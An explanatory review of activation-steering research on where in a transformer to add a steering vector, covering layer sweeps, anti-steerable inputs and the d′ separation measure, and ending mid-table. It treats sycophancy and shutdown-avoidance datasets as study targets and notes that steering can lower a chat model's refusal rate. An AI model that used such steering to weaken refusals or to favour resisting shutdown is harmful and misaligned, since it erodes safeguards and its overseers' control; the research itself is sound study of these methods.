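# Where to steer a transformer: why the best layer and token differ across models and datasets, and how far steered outputs can be predicted

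## What activation steering is and what has to be chosen

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations while it generates text. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. Researchers have used steering to make chat models more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with whatever the user says), to make them refuse requests more or less often, and to shift the topic or mood of their prose. It also takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. The method does not include a rule for where in the network to add the vector, or how strongly.

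### The residual stream and the steering equation

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

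Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as encoding little more than the current token at the first layer and a prediction of the next token at the last. A fixed unembedding matrix converts the last vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

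Steering interferes at one layer, ℓ. If h is the residual stream there, the intervention replaces it:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged. The layers after ℓ then process the altered vector as usual. Because attention carries information forward, a push at one token can alter the predictions at every later token, but never at an earlier one. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. This dependence causes most of the difficulties with the method.

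### Building the vector

The usual recipe works by contrast. A researcher collects N pairs of texts, one of each pair showing the behaviour and the other not, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at layer ℓ. With a⁺ for an activation from a positive example and a⁻ for one from a negative example, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, which is why the method is called difference-in-means. For example, if the positive activations are (3, 1) and (5, 1) and their negative partners are (1, 2) and (1, 0), the pairwise differences are (2, −1) and (4, 1), and their average is (3, 0). The second number differs in opposite directions in the two pairs, so those differences cancel. Averaging over more pairs cancels more of this noise.

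Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, builds each pair of texts from a multiple-choice question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example for short-sightedness about rewards, which asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Both texts contain the whole question, but one ends with the letter for the 10 dollars and the other with the letter for the 100. Braun records the activation at that letter. The text before it is identical in both, so it drops out of the subtraction. The letter would not drop out if the short-sighted answer were always B, so *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomised which letter stood for the behaviour.

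### The four choices

Anyone who steers a model has to settle four things: the source of the vector, the layer, the token positions and the strength.

Steering vectors can come from sources other than multiple-choice letters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) contrasts whole responses to a shared prompt. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features. Difference-in-means remains the default, with some justification. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared it with other ways of deriving a vector and found that it did best on most datasets.

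A steering location consists of a layer and one or more token positions. The researcher chooses a location for reading activations and another for adding the vector, and the two can differ. CAA, for example, reads activations at the answer letter but adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a difference-in-means vector for each layer and token position, from which researchers select by hand or with a statistic. They also have to choose the steering strength. Even with the token positions fixed, 32 layers and seven strengths make 224 settings to try.

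The earliest work chose the layer and the coefficient by trial. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplied the result by a coefficient, and added it to the residual stream of a new prompt at a chosen position. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, they built a vector for the topic of weddings and tried it at successive layers. It worked even at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, against about 2% without steering. But the paper doesn't identify a single best layer. It describes the middle layers as the most effective in general, and its tests of the wedding vector on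 word prediction used layer 16.

Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs instead of one and searched for a layer more systematically. In a layer sweep, they steered at every layer in turn, with α at −1 and at 1, and looked for the largest effect. They found it at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They measured the effect on held-out multiple-choice test questions, then also steered free text at layer 13. Tan and colleagues later ran their sweeps on separate validation data, which is safer because a layer picked on the test questions will look somewhat better on those questions than it would on new ones.

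*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 without sweeping over layers, on the ground that half the network then remains to act on the added vector. The vector is a difference of averages, scaled to length 1 and added at every token position. Decoding is greedy, meaning the system always takes the most probable token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α alone.

### Multiple choice and free text

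Which location is best depends on the test. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt ends just before the answer letter, and the researcher compares the model's scores for the two letters, so the test measures only one token. In a free-text test, the model writes a whole reply without being given answer options, and a judge, usually another language model, rates how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies on a scale from 1 to 10.

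Multiple-choice tests are quick and exact, but they can mislead. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published CAA vectors on both multiple choice and free text. The refusal vector produced a large gain on the answer letters but no increase in free text, where the estimated effect was −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The sycophancy vector produced no gain on the letters but a rise of 1.11 points in free text. There is a hint of this in the original CAA figures, where adding the sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter model lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Judges' errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the two tests, since the judging panel's ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 blinded responses.

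*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also finds that sycophancy steering carries over to free text, with mean scores of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal steering carries over less cleanly. Negative steering lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. The two studies disagree on hallucination. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a clear positive effect in both settings, whereas in *How Far Can You Steer?* steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Free-text results are firmer evidence of what users would see, but they are not yet consistent.

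Steering can fail because the behaviour does not appear (under-steering) or because the text becomes incoherent, with or without the behaviour (over-steering). Over-steering becomes more likely as α grows, and it is visible in free text but not in a single token. *How Far Can You Steer?* discarded 12 of 288 matched sets of replies because at least one reply in each never ended.

### Measuring steerability

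For multiple-choice tests Tan and colleagues score the model's preference by the logit difference, the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit difference of zero means the two answers are equally likely. If they are the only candidates, a difference of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the target. Tan and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities because softmax is nonlinear, so the logit difference is likely to respond more linearly to a change in the activations.

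They then measure m at several strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope is the steerability. Suppose the scores for the question about the 10 dollars are −1.2, 0.4 and 1.8 at α = −1, 0 and 1. Because these strengths are one unit apart, the fitted slope is half the difference between the outer scores, (1.8 − (−1.2))/2 = 1.5. Each unit of strength adds about 1.5 to the score, and the probability of the short-sighted answer rises from 23% to 60% to 86%.

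Suppose another question from the same dataset gives 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8. Its slope is (0.8 − 2.0)/2 = −0.6. The model favours the target answer at all three strengths, but the vector weakens that preference instead of strengthening it. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable. The average slope of the two questions is 0.45, so the dataset looks reasonably steerable even though the vector fails on half of it. In several of the datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, almost half the inputs had negative slopes.

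A slope can also miss an effect. The hallucination scores of 2.08, 1.86 and 2.08 would give a slope of zero, the same as if steering had done nothing. The term "steerability" has no standard meaning. Khan and colleagues use it for the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points, so in their work a low number means the direction is easy to steer.

### Why equal strength is not an equal push

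The same α can be a shove at one layer and a nudge at another, because activations usually get longer with depth. The cause lies in the running sum. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)

 treats the stream as a direct sum of everything that earlier steps have added. If all the additions had the same size and unrelated directions, the sum would grow with the square root of their number: twice as long after four additions as after one, eight times as long after 64. The design in the Beam report divides by that square root to hold the length steady, but most models have no such correction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that growth is faster when updates point partly along the existing stream, and that only updates which systematically oppose the stream would prevent it. *Angular Steering* (2025) measured exponential growth in every model it tested,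 with different patterns even within one model family.

Adding a steering vector of length 10 is a push of 20% for an activation of length 50, but only 5% for one of length 200. Layers normalise the residual stream before they read it, so its direction matters more to them than its length. The same vector also turns a shorter activation further. If it is at right angles to the activation, it turns the one of length 50 by about 11 degrees and the one of length 200 by about 3. Activation length can jump within a few layers. In Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues report lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24.

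A layer sweep at constant α may therefore vary the push's size relative to the activation as well as its location. Difference-in-means vectors may partly offset this, since longer activations can produce longer differences, but vectors scaled to length 1 do not. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets α as a fraction of the current activation's length, so 0.2 means a 20% push at any layer of any model. This also adjusts for differences in activation length between prompts at a single layer, which *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found to be much larger in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models.

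### The logit lens and the downstream Jacobian

The logit lens is one of two tools often used to explain why one layer works better than another. It applies the model's final output layer directly to an activation from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between. This ranks tokens by how strongly the activation already favours them. If "wedding" tops the list at layer 20, the concept can already be decoded by the output layer at that point. The method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. This assumption is weakest in early layers, where the rankings are often meaningless.

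The downstream Jacobian, defined for steering in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), accounts for the layers between the steered activation and the logits. It is a matrix with a row for each logit and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which that logit changes when that number changes slightly. If αv is small, multiplying the matrix by αv gives the approximate change in all the logits.

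For a multiple-choice question, only two rows matter, and g is the row for the target answer minus the row for the other answer. The steerability for small pushes is g · v. With the vector v = (3, 0) from the earlier example, an input where g = (0.5, 0.1) has a slope of 1.5 and an input where g = (−0.2, 0.4) has a slope of −0.6, which are the slopes of the two questions above. The same vector gives different slopes because g depends on the input. It also depends on the layer, and for larger pushes g is no longer a reliable guide.

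Researchers have therefore had to ask what determines where a steering vector works best and whether they can predict the model's output before generating it.

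## The view that one middle layer serves each model

The simplest view is that the best layer depends only on the model. A researcher sweeps the layers once, finds a good one near the middle of the network, and uses it for every behaviour. If this is right, the steering location is a minor setting, and most steering failures have other causes.

Testing 224 combinations of layer and strength for each of 40 behaviours takes 8,960 tests. If the first behaviour's sweep also settles the layer for the other 39, each of those needs only seven tests, one per strength, and the total falls to 497. Researchers still choose layers this way. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) sweeps every layer and then fixes one for each model, although it picks the layer with the most balanced effect in the two directions instead of the largest effect. Even *Sweep Less, Steer More*,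 which holds that researchers must repeat the sweep for each new setting, searches only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found little steerability outside that range.

### Forty datasets and one layer per model

The main evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who extended the CAA tests from seven behaviours to 40 datasets. Most of these come from Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 test questions on each of more than 100 traits. Tan and colleagues randomly chose three datasets from each category of persona questions, which cover political and religious views, moral theories, personality traits and interests. They added the AI risk datasets from the CAA work, which cover traits such as corrigibility (willingness to accept a change of goals) and the wish to avoid being shut down. They also included a sycophancy dataset and TruthfulQA, which tests whether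 a model repeats common falsehoods. A typical persona question quotes a statement, asks whether the model would say it, and offers Yes and No under the letters A and B.

They split each dataset 40:10:50, so a dataset of 1,000 questions has 400 for building the vector, 100 for choosing the layer and 500 for the test. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt and measured steerability at every layer, using seven strengths half a unit apart. The table gives the layer that was best for many of the datasets in each model, and its depth as a fraction of the model's layer count.

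| Model | Total layers | Best layer | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 40 | 21 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 14 | 0.54 |

Tan and colleagues call the best layer "remarkably consistent" across datasets. They used layer 13 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 in Qwen for all their later experiments.

Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep in both models on the datasets that steered worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. They ran this check because the shared layer might have been wrong for those datasets, which would then look unsteerable only because they were steered at the wrong layer. This result is the strongest support for the view, since a badly chosen layer was the most likely explanation for the failures.

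However, the published layer curves cover only some of the 40 datasets, and the paper does not quantify the agreement. A useful measure would be how much steerability each dataset loses at the shared layer compared with its own best layer. If the loss is small, it hardly matters whether the peak falls on layer 13 or layer 15.

### Sweeps in the Llama 2 family

The CAA experiments suggest that choosing a layer slightly away from the best one does little harm. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from neighbouring layers of Llama 2 point in similar directions. Vectors built at layer 13 still worked when added at other layers of the same model, and they worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Llama 2 7B seems to have a broad usable region that ends just past the halfway point. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat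 model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15.

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best layer to steer scales with model size. They steered at every layer of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, using refusal vectors and multiple-choice questions. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through the layers, at roughly layers 13, 16 and 32 respectively. This is close to Tan and colleagues' layer 30 in the largest model, and fairly close to the layer 14 or 15 that Panickssery and colleagues usually found best in the 13-billion-parameter model. The effects of steering towards and away from refusal peaked two layers apart in the smallest model, one layer apart in the middle one and at the same layer in the largest.

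Relative depth is a fair guide to the best layer within one model family, but the best relative depth shifts between families. If Tan and colleagues had applied the 0.4 rule to Qwen, they would have steered at layer 16, five layers before the peak. The exact middle of Llama-2-7B is also layer 16, right next to the steep drop. The evidence is better for sweeping the layers once per model than for skipping the sweep and using the middle layer.

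### Why the middle should work

Tan and colleagues expect each layer to capture a different level of abstraction, and steering to work best at the layer whose level matches the concept. A disposition such as sycophancy should then be represented in the middle layers, between the early layers that represent the current token and the late layers that represent the next one.

They present this as a loose expectation and do not test it. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding. If the layer has to match the concept, more concrete concepts should peak at other layers, and one layer should not work for everything. The 40 datasets cannot resolve this, because nearly all of them are about the model's attitudes and dispositions, which may well share one level of abstraction. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, which steered towards a topic, did peak much earlier, an eighth of the way through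 the network, but a single vector in an older model is weak evidence.

The other reason is practical: steering at a middle layer leaves half the network to respond to the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives this reason for steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 40 of 80. The behaviour it studied was asking the user for clarification instead of answering. A simple classifier could tell which of the two the model was about to do from the activation just before the first word of the reply, with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 at the layers tested from 36 to 76. Accuracy was too similar across these layers to determine where to steer, so the need to leave enough later layers favoured an earlier one.

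Steering at layer 40 worked well. On 50 test prompts, the model asked for clarification in 40% of its replies without steering, in none at a strength of −12 and in 86% at a strength of 12. Both strengths were large relative to the median activation at that layer, which had a length of 12.1, but the text stayed fluent. The experiment shows that a middle layer can work without a sweep, but it does not compare layer 40 with layer 20 or layer 60.

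The number of layers left after the steered one explains only part of what the sweeps found. In Llama 2 7B, the effect of the layer-13 vectors drops when they are applied at about layer 17, even though about 15 layers still remain. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by this point, so changing it has less effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) calls steering at the middle layer the standard heuristic and reports that it had no effect in a test of redirecting completions between entities on two small models.

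### Inputs that move the wrong way

With the layer fixed, Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs instead of averages. For every behaviour they found a wide range of slopes, some negative. The slopes formed one cluster around a high median in the dataset on accepting a neutral change of goals, but two clusters in the dataset on short-sighted choices about rewards. In some datasets one of the clusters lay below zero, so the anti-steerable inputs were a distinct group rather than just the tail of a wide spread. In the worst cases, these inputs made up almost half the total.

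Tan and colleagues also regard many behaviours as unsteerable because their median slopes were so low. They suggest that the datasets may have been too small or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour along a single direction, or that one label may cover several separate behaviours.

These results show that steering is unreliable at the layer that works best on average. They are usually taken to show that it is unreliable even at the right layer, but the best layer may differ between inputs. The sweeps could not detect this because they compared each dataset's mean response. If one input moved backwards at layer 13 and forwards at layer 18, and another did the reverse, the two would cancel in the average.

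Anti-steerable inputs also occur with vectors that aren't built by difference-in-means. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) builds its vectors with a curvature-based method and reports the share of inputs that move the wrong way at the best layer for each task. It covers four tasks in a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. The share is between 25% and 71% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and zero for sentiment steering in Qwen.

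### The bias towards certain answers

Some of the spread comes from how the answers are labelled. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often steers better when the target answer carries a particular letter, an effect they call steerability bias. The model was easier to steer when B stood for the behaviour in the dataset on neutral changes of goals, and when A did in a dataset on whether the model knows it is a language model. Where the answers were Yes and No, steering towards Yes was generally easier, with many exceptions.

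A made-up example shows how such a bias can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose the vector pushes towards the behaviour with a slope of 0.75 and also, by accident, towards the letter B with a slope of 1.25. The total slope is 2.0 when B stands for the behaviour, but −0.5 when A does, because the push towards B then works against the behaviour. If each letter stands for the behaviour equally often, half the inputs are anti-steerable even though the average slope is 0.75.

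Randomising the letters should have cancelled the accidental part, but the bias remained. Calibration, a common remedy for models that favour one letter, doesn't help either. It adds a constant to a letter's score, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

The answer's letter and the choice between Yes and No explain much of the variation between inputs in some datasets. In others, most of the variation remains unexplained, and Tan and colleagues suspect further biases of the same kind. A vector with an unwanted bias towards B will have it even at the layer where the vector works best, so missing the best layer does not explain these problems.

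### Differences between datasets, prompts and model sizes

Two models steered at different depths largely agree about which behaviours are easy to steer, though they might well disagree if the layer were the main source of failure. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by steerability in Llama-2-7B and in Qwen-1.5-14B, which differ in size, architecture and training data. The rank correlation was 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order). Comparisons that included Gemma-2-2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama also gave high correlations. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

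The rank correlation between models supports the view that location is minor, but it compares only the order of the datasets, not the size of the effects. All the models also answered the same questions in the same format, so a badly written dataset would have steered poorly in each of them. The agreement is weaker for the spread of slopes within a dataset, where the correlation between the two models was 0.47. The model therefore affects which behaviours steer erratically more than it affects which behaviours steer well.

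Tan and colleagues then kept the layer and changed the prompt. They built vectors under an ordinary system prompt and applied them under prompts with an added line meant to make the model show or suppress the behaviour. For the dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, they added a statement that humans were, or were not, watching. Datasets that steered well under the ordinary prompt mostly did so under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steerability was lower on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and some datasets fell far from the trend.

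To see what the loss depends on, they divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built under the new prompt. A ratio of 1 means that the transfer caused no loss. The ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the ratio and the gap in behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Even a weak tendency is inconvenient, because people usually want steering for behaviour that the model would not otherwise show, and vectors tend to transfer less well in those cases.

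The right relative depth does not preserve the strength of the effect in larger models either. Ali and colleagues summarise the peak effect y for a model with x billion parameters as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for the smallest Llama 2 model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Ali and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers to three models, so it describes those models but is poor evidence about a fourth. The decline itself is clear. They suspect that the additional computation after the steered layer overwhelms the vector's effect. If so, having more layers after the steered one is not always an advantage.

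### Where the evidence runs out

Every sweep by Tan and colleagues measures a single answer token. They justify this by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally matched free-text results, and they checked that A and B were consistently the two highest-scoring tokens. Later comparisons found weaker agreement between the two kinds of test, as with the CAA vectors for refusal and sycophancy. *Sweep Less, Steer More* also warns that conclusions from one-token tests need not hold for open-ended text. The shared format may also explain the shared layer. All 40 datasets require the model to work out which letter to give, and layer 13 may be a good place to interfere with that step, whatever the question is about.

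Steering strength also makes layers hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues used the same strength at every layer and acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice of layer. The slopes that Tan and colleagues report have the same weakness, because a longer vector produces a steeper slope for each unit of strength. They respond with the plausible assumption that difference-in-means vectors come with a suitable length, so that a strength of 1 means the same at every layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* avoids this assumption by tuning the strength separately at each layer.

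The case also rests on difference-in-means vectors in chat models from 2023 and 2024. With the curvature-based vectors of *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, the best layer is no longer consistent. For sycophancy it was 14 in both Qwen and Llama and 19 in Mistral, but for refusal it was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. For toxicity the order reversed, with layer 10 in Qwen, 20 in Llama and 21 in Mistral. These results are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, because the tasks and models differ as well as the vectors, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* recommends choosing the layer with the fewest anti-steerable inputs rather than the steepest average slope. Still, the layer chosen by a sweep on refusal in Llama would be ten layers too early for toxicity.

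## The view that the best layer is where contrasting examples separate

If the best layer differs between behaviours, researchers might be able to find it by measuring something at each layer. One candidate is the separation between the positive and negative activations used to build the steering vector. The two groups are far apart at some layers and overlap at others, and on this view a vector steers well at the layers where they are far apart. A researcher could then choose a layer before steering anything, because building the vector already requires these activations.

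On this view, adding the vector moves nearly every negative activation into the region of the positive ones if the two groups are compact and distinct. If the groups overlap, many activations end up in a region that doesn't clearly represent either answer.

### How d′ measures separation

The discriminability index, written d′, expresses the separation as one number. The calculation starts from the two group means at a layer, μ⁺ and μ⁻. The steering vector v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ runs from the negative mean to the positive one, and μ is the point halfway between them. Each activation a is then projected onto the line through the two means, which gives it a position on that line:

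κ = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by ‖v‖² and doubling the result always puts the means at −1 and +1. For example, the positive mean is the midpoint plus half of v, so its κ is 2 × ½ = 1.

The earlier example of building a vector used positive activations (3, 1) and (5, 1) and negative activations (1, 2) and (1, 0). Their means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the midpoint is (2.5, 1) and v is (3, 0). The positive activations land at 0.33 and 1.67, and both negative ones land at −1. The negative activations differ only in their second number, which doesn't affect where they land because v's second number is 0.

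The last step divides the distance between the means, which is now always 2, by the pooled spread of the two groups:

d′ = 2 / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of κ in the positive and negative groups. In the example they are 0.67 and 0, so the pooled spread is 0.47 and d′ is about 4.2.

Now suppose the pooled spread is 0.5 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 24, so d′ is 2/0.5 = 4 at layer 14 and 2/1.6 = 1.25 at layer 24. If both groups are bell-shaped and equally wide, about 2% of the examples at layer 14 lie on the wrong side of the midpoint, compared with 27% at layer 24. Adding v at strength 1 raises κ by exactly 2 at either layer, which moves the average negative example to the positive mean. But afterward, 98% of the negative examples are on the positive side at layer 14 and only 73% at layer 24.

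The index d′ doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations. If every activation at a layer were ten times as long, the spread and the gap between the means would both grow tenfold, and d′ would stay the same. This makes it suitable for comparing layers, since activations usually get longer with depth. For the same reason, d′ doesn't help in choosing a steering strength, so the researcher still has to tune it.

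### Thirty-six behaviours at one layer

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used d′ to study why steering works much better for some behaviours than others. They built CAA vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

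They compared these results with d′ and with directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences of which it is the mean. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Datasets that scored high on either measure had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun's thesis reports statistically significant rank correlations between each measure and a dataset's steerability rank, mean effect, and share of anti-steerable inputs.

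The thesis also shows that the vector is shorter when the differences it averages point in different directions, because they partly cancel. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences are about twice as long as their average, and in the least steerable ones they are more than four times as long. If the differences within a dataset all had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable, so even in the best datasets the differences don't all point in the same direction.

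This cancellation complicates the comparison, since a dataset with little agreement could look unsteerable partly because its vector is short.

Braun and his co-authors also trained vectors on seven types of prompt, built from different combinations of a prefilled answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no prompt type clearly worked better than the rest, and steering mostly worked badly on the same datasets whichever type was used. They conclude that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data is unlikely to fix it.

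All of these experiments used layer 13. They are good evidence about which behaviours steer well at a given layer, but a measure that predicts this could still fail to pick the best layer for a given behaviour.

### Does separation also rank the layers?

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared layers as well as datasets. They used six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety). They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. They built the steering vector and measured separation on half of each dataset, then measured steerability on the other half.

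The main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the two groups. This ratio would equal d′²/2 if all the variance lay along the steering vector, but it also counts variance in every other direction. Across all six models, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for somewhat more than half of the variance in steerability. Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well. The intrinsic dimension of the activation differences, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, predicted little.

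A correlation like this could arise because some datasets are easy at every layer, or because some layers are good for every dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked both. Controlling for the layer amounts to subtracting each layer's average from its observations. This leaves only differences between datasets, and the rank correlation was 0.72. When they controlled for the dataset, leaving only differences between layers, it was 0.56, ranging from 0.43 in the larger Qwen model to 0.70 in the smaller Llama.

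The figure of 0.56 is the relevant one for choosing a layer. Separation helps predict which layers steer well, though it is better at predicting which datasets do. Part of its predictive value for layers may be of little practical use, because a measure can reach a fairly high correlation by distinguishing unusable layers from usable ones, while researchers mostly need to choose among the usable ones. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, average steerability peaked at layer 25, but the signal-to-noise ratio predicted differences between datasets best at layer 38. In the Gemma and Llama models, the two layers were at most four apart.

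As a partial check on vector length, Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated steerability on the persona datasets with the squared length of the vector alone. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, and in the smaller Qwen length predicted steerability better than the full ratio did. In the two Llama models the correlation was close to zero (−0.03 and 0.12), while the full ratio's correlation with steerability was still 0.70 and 0.65. Length therefore explains a good part of the result in some models and almost none in others.

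To find out why separation is predictive, they built artificial activations with a known "true" direction, mixed in background features at random, and computed the difference-in-means vector. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active background features was only −0.33. Good separation thus indicates that averaging has recovered the right direction. But the artificial setup has no later layers or output, so it cannot show that a model would respond to that direction.

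### Choosing a layer with d′

*Sweep Less, Steer More* tests the idea most directly, by steering at the layers with the highest d′ and comparing the results with a full sweep. It covers five of the CAA behaviours (sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct and preference for immediate rewards) in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each multiple-choice dataset had 300 training, 50 validation and 50 test questions. The full sweep tried 22 layers at five strengths from 1 to 10, which took 110 runs per behaviour and model.

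Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs. Steering at the top three layers, and keeping whichever does best on the validation questions, takes 15. The study scores each choice by the share of the possible gain it recovers:

(accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

For corrigibility in Gemma, accuracy was 0.44 without steering, 0.84 at the layer with the highest d′ and 0.92 at the best layer in the sweep. The layer with the highest d′ therefore achieved 0.40 of the best layer's 0.48 gain, or 83%, which is also the median over all pairs of model and behaviour that steering improved. With the top three layers by d′, the median rises to 97%. The median shortfall in accuracy from the best layer is 0.04 for the top layer and 0.02 for the top three, or two questions and one question out of 50.

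Some of the chosen layers did poorly compared with the medians. Results were worst for hallucination in all three models. In Llama, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised accuracy from 0.36 to 0.48, only 27% of the gain from steering at the best layer, which reached 0.80. The top three layers reached 0.66. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the chosen layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82.

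These failures do not correspond to low separation, so the highest d′ is not a reliable sign of whether the layer is well chosen. For hallucination, the highest d′ was between 5 and 6, depending on the model. For survival instinct it never exceeded 1.9, yet the chosen layer matched the best one in Llama and Qwen.

The study also compares d′ with the full sweep, but not with the simpler baseline of always using the same three middle layers. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for multiple choice were all between 11 and 18, except for sycophancy in Llama, where the best was layer 20. Three well-spaced layers in that range might also have recovered much of the gain. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 97% comes from d′ and how much from a broad region in which many layers work. *Predictable Steering*, an earlier version of the work by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, claimed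 that d′ identifies the optimal layer. The later wording, that d′ identifies layers that perform well, fits the results better.

### Vectors built from free text

For free text, which is a harder test, *Sweep Less, Steer More* builds new vectors instead of reusing those from the answer letters. The model wrote two replies to each prompt, one under a system prompt that called for the behaviour and one under a system prompt that called for its opposite. This gave 128 pairs for training and 32 each for validation and testing. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered replies for fluency and for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The study discarded any combination of layer and strength that made more than three of the 32 replies not fluent.

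A reply has many tokens, so the study tried three ways of turning each example into one activation. It averaged the activations over all the reply's tokens, used the activation at the reply's last token, or used the activation at the prompt's last token. In the first two cases, it removed the system prompt before recording the activations. For each method, the table gives the median share of the possible gain and the highest d′ reached with any behaviour, model and layer.

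| Source of the vector | Gain at top layer | Gain at top three layers | Highest d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (multiple choice) | 83% | 97% | 10.0 |
| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% | 6.9 |
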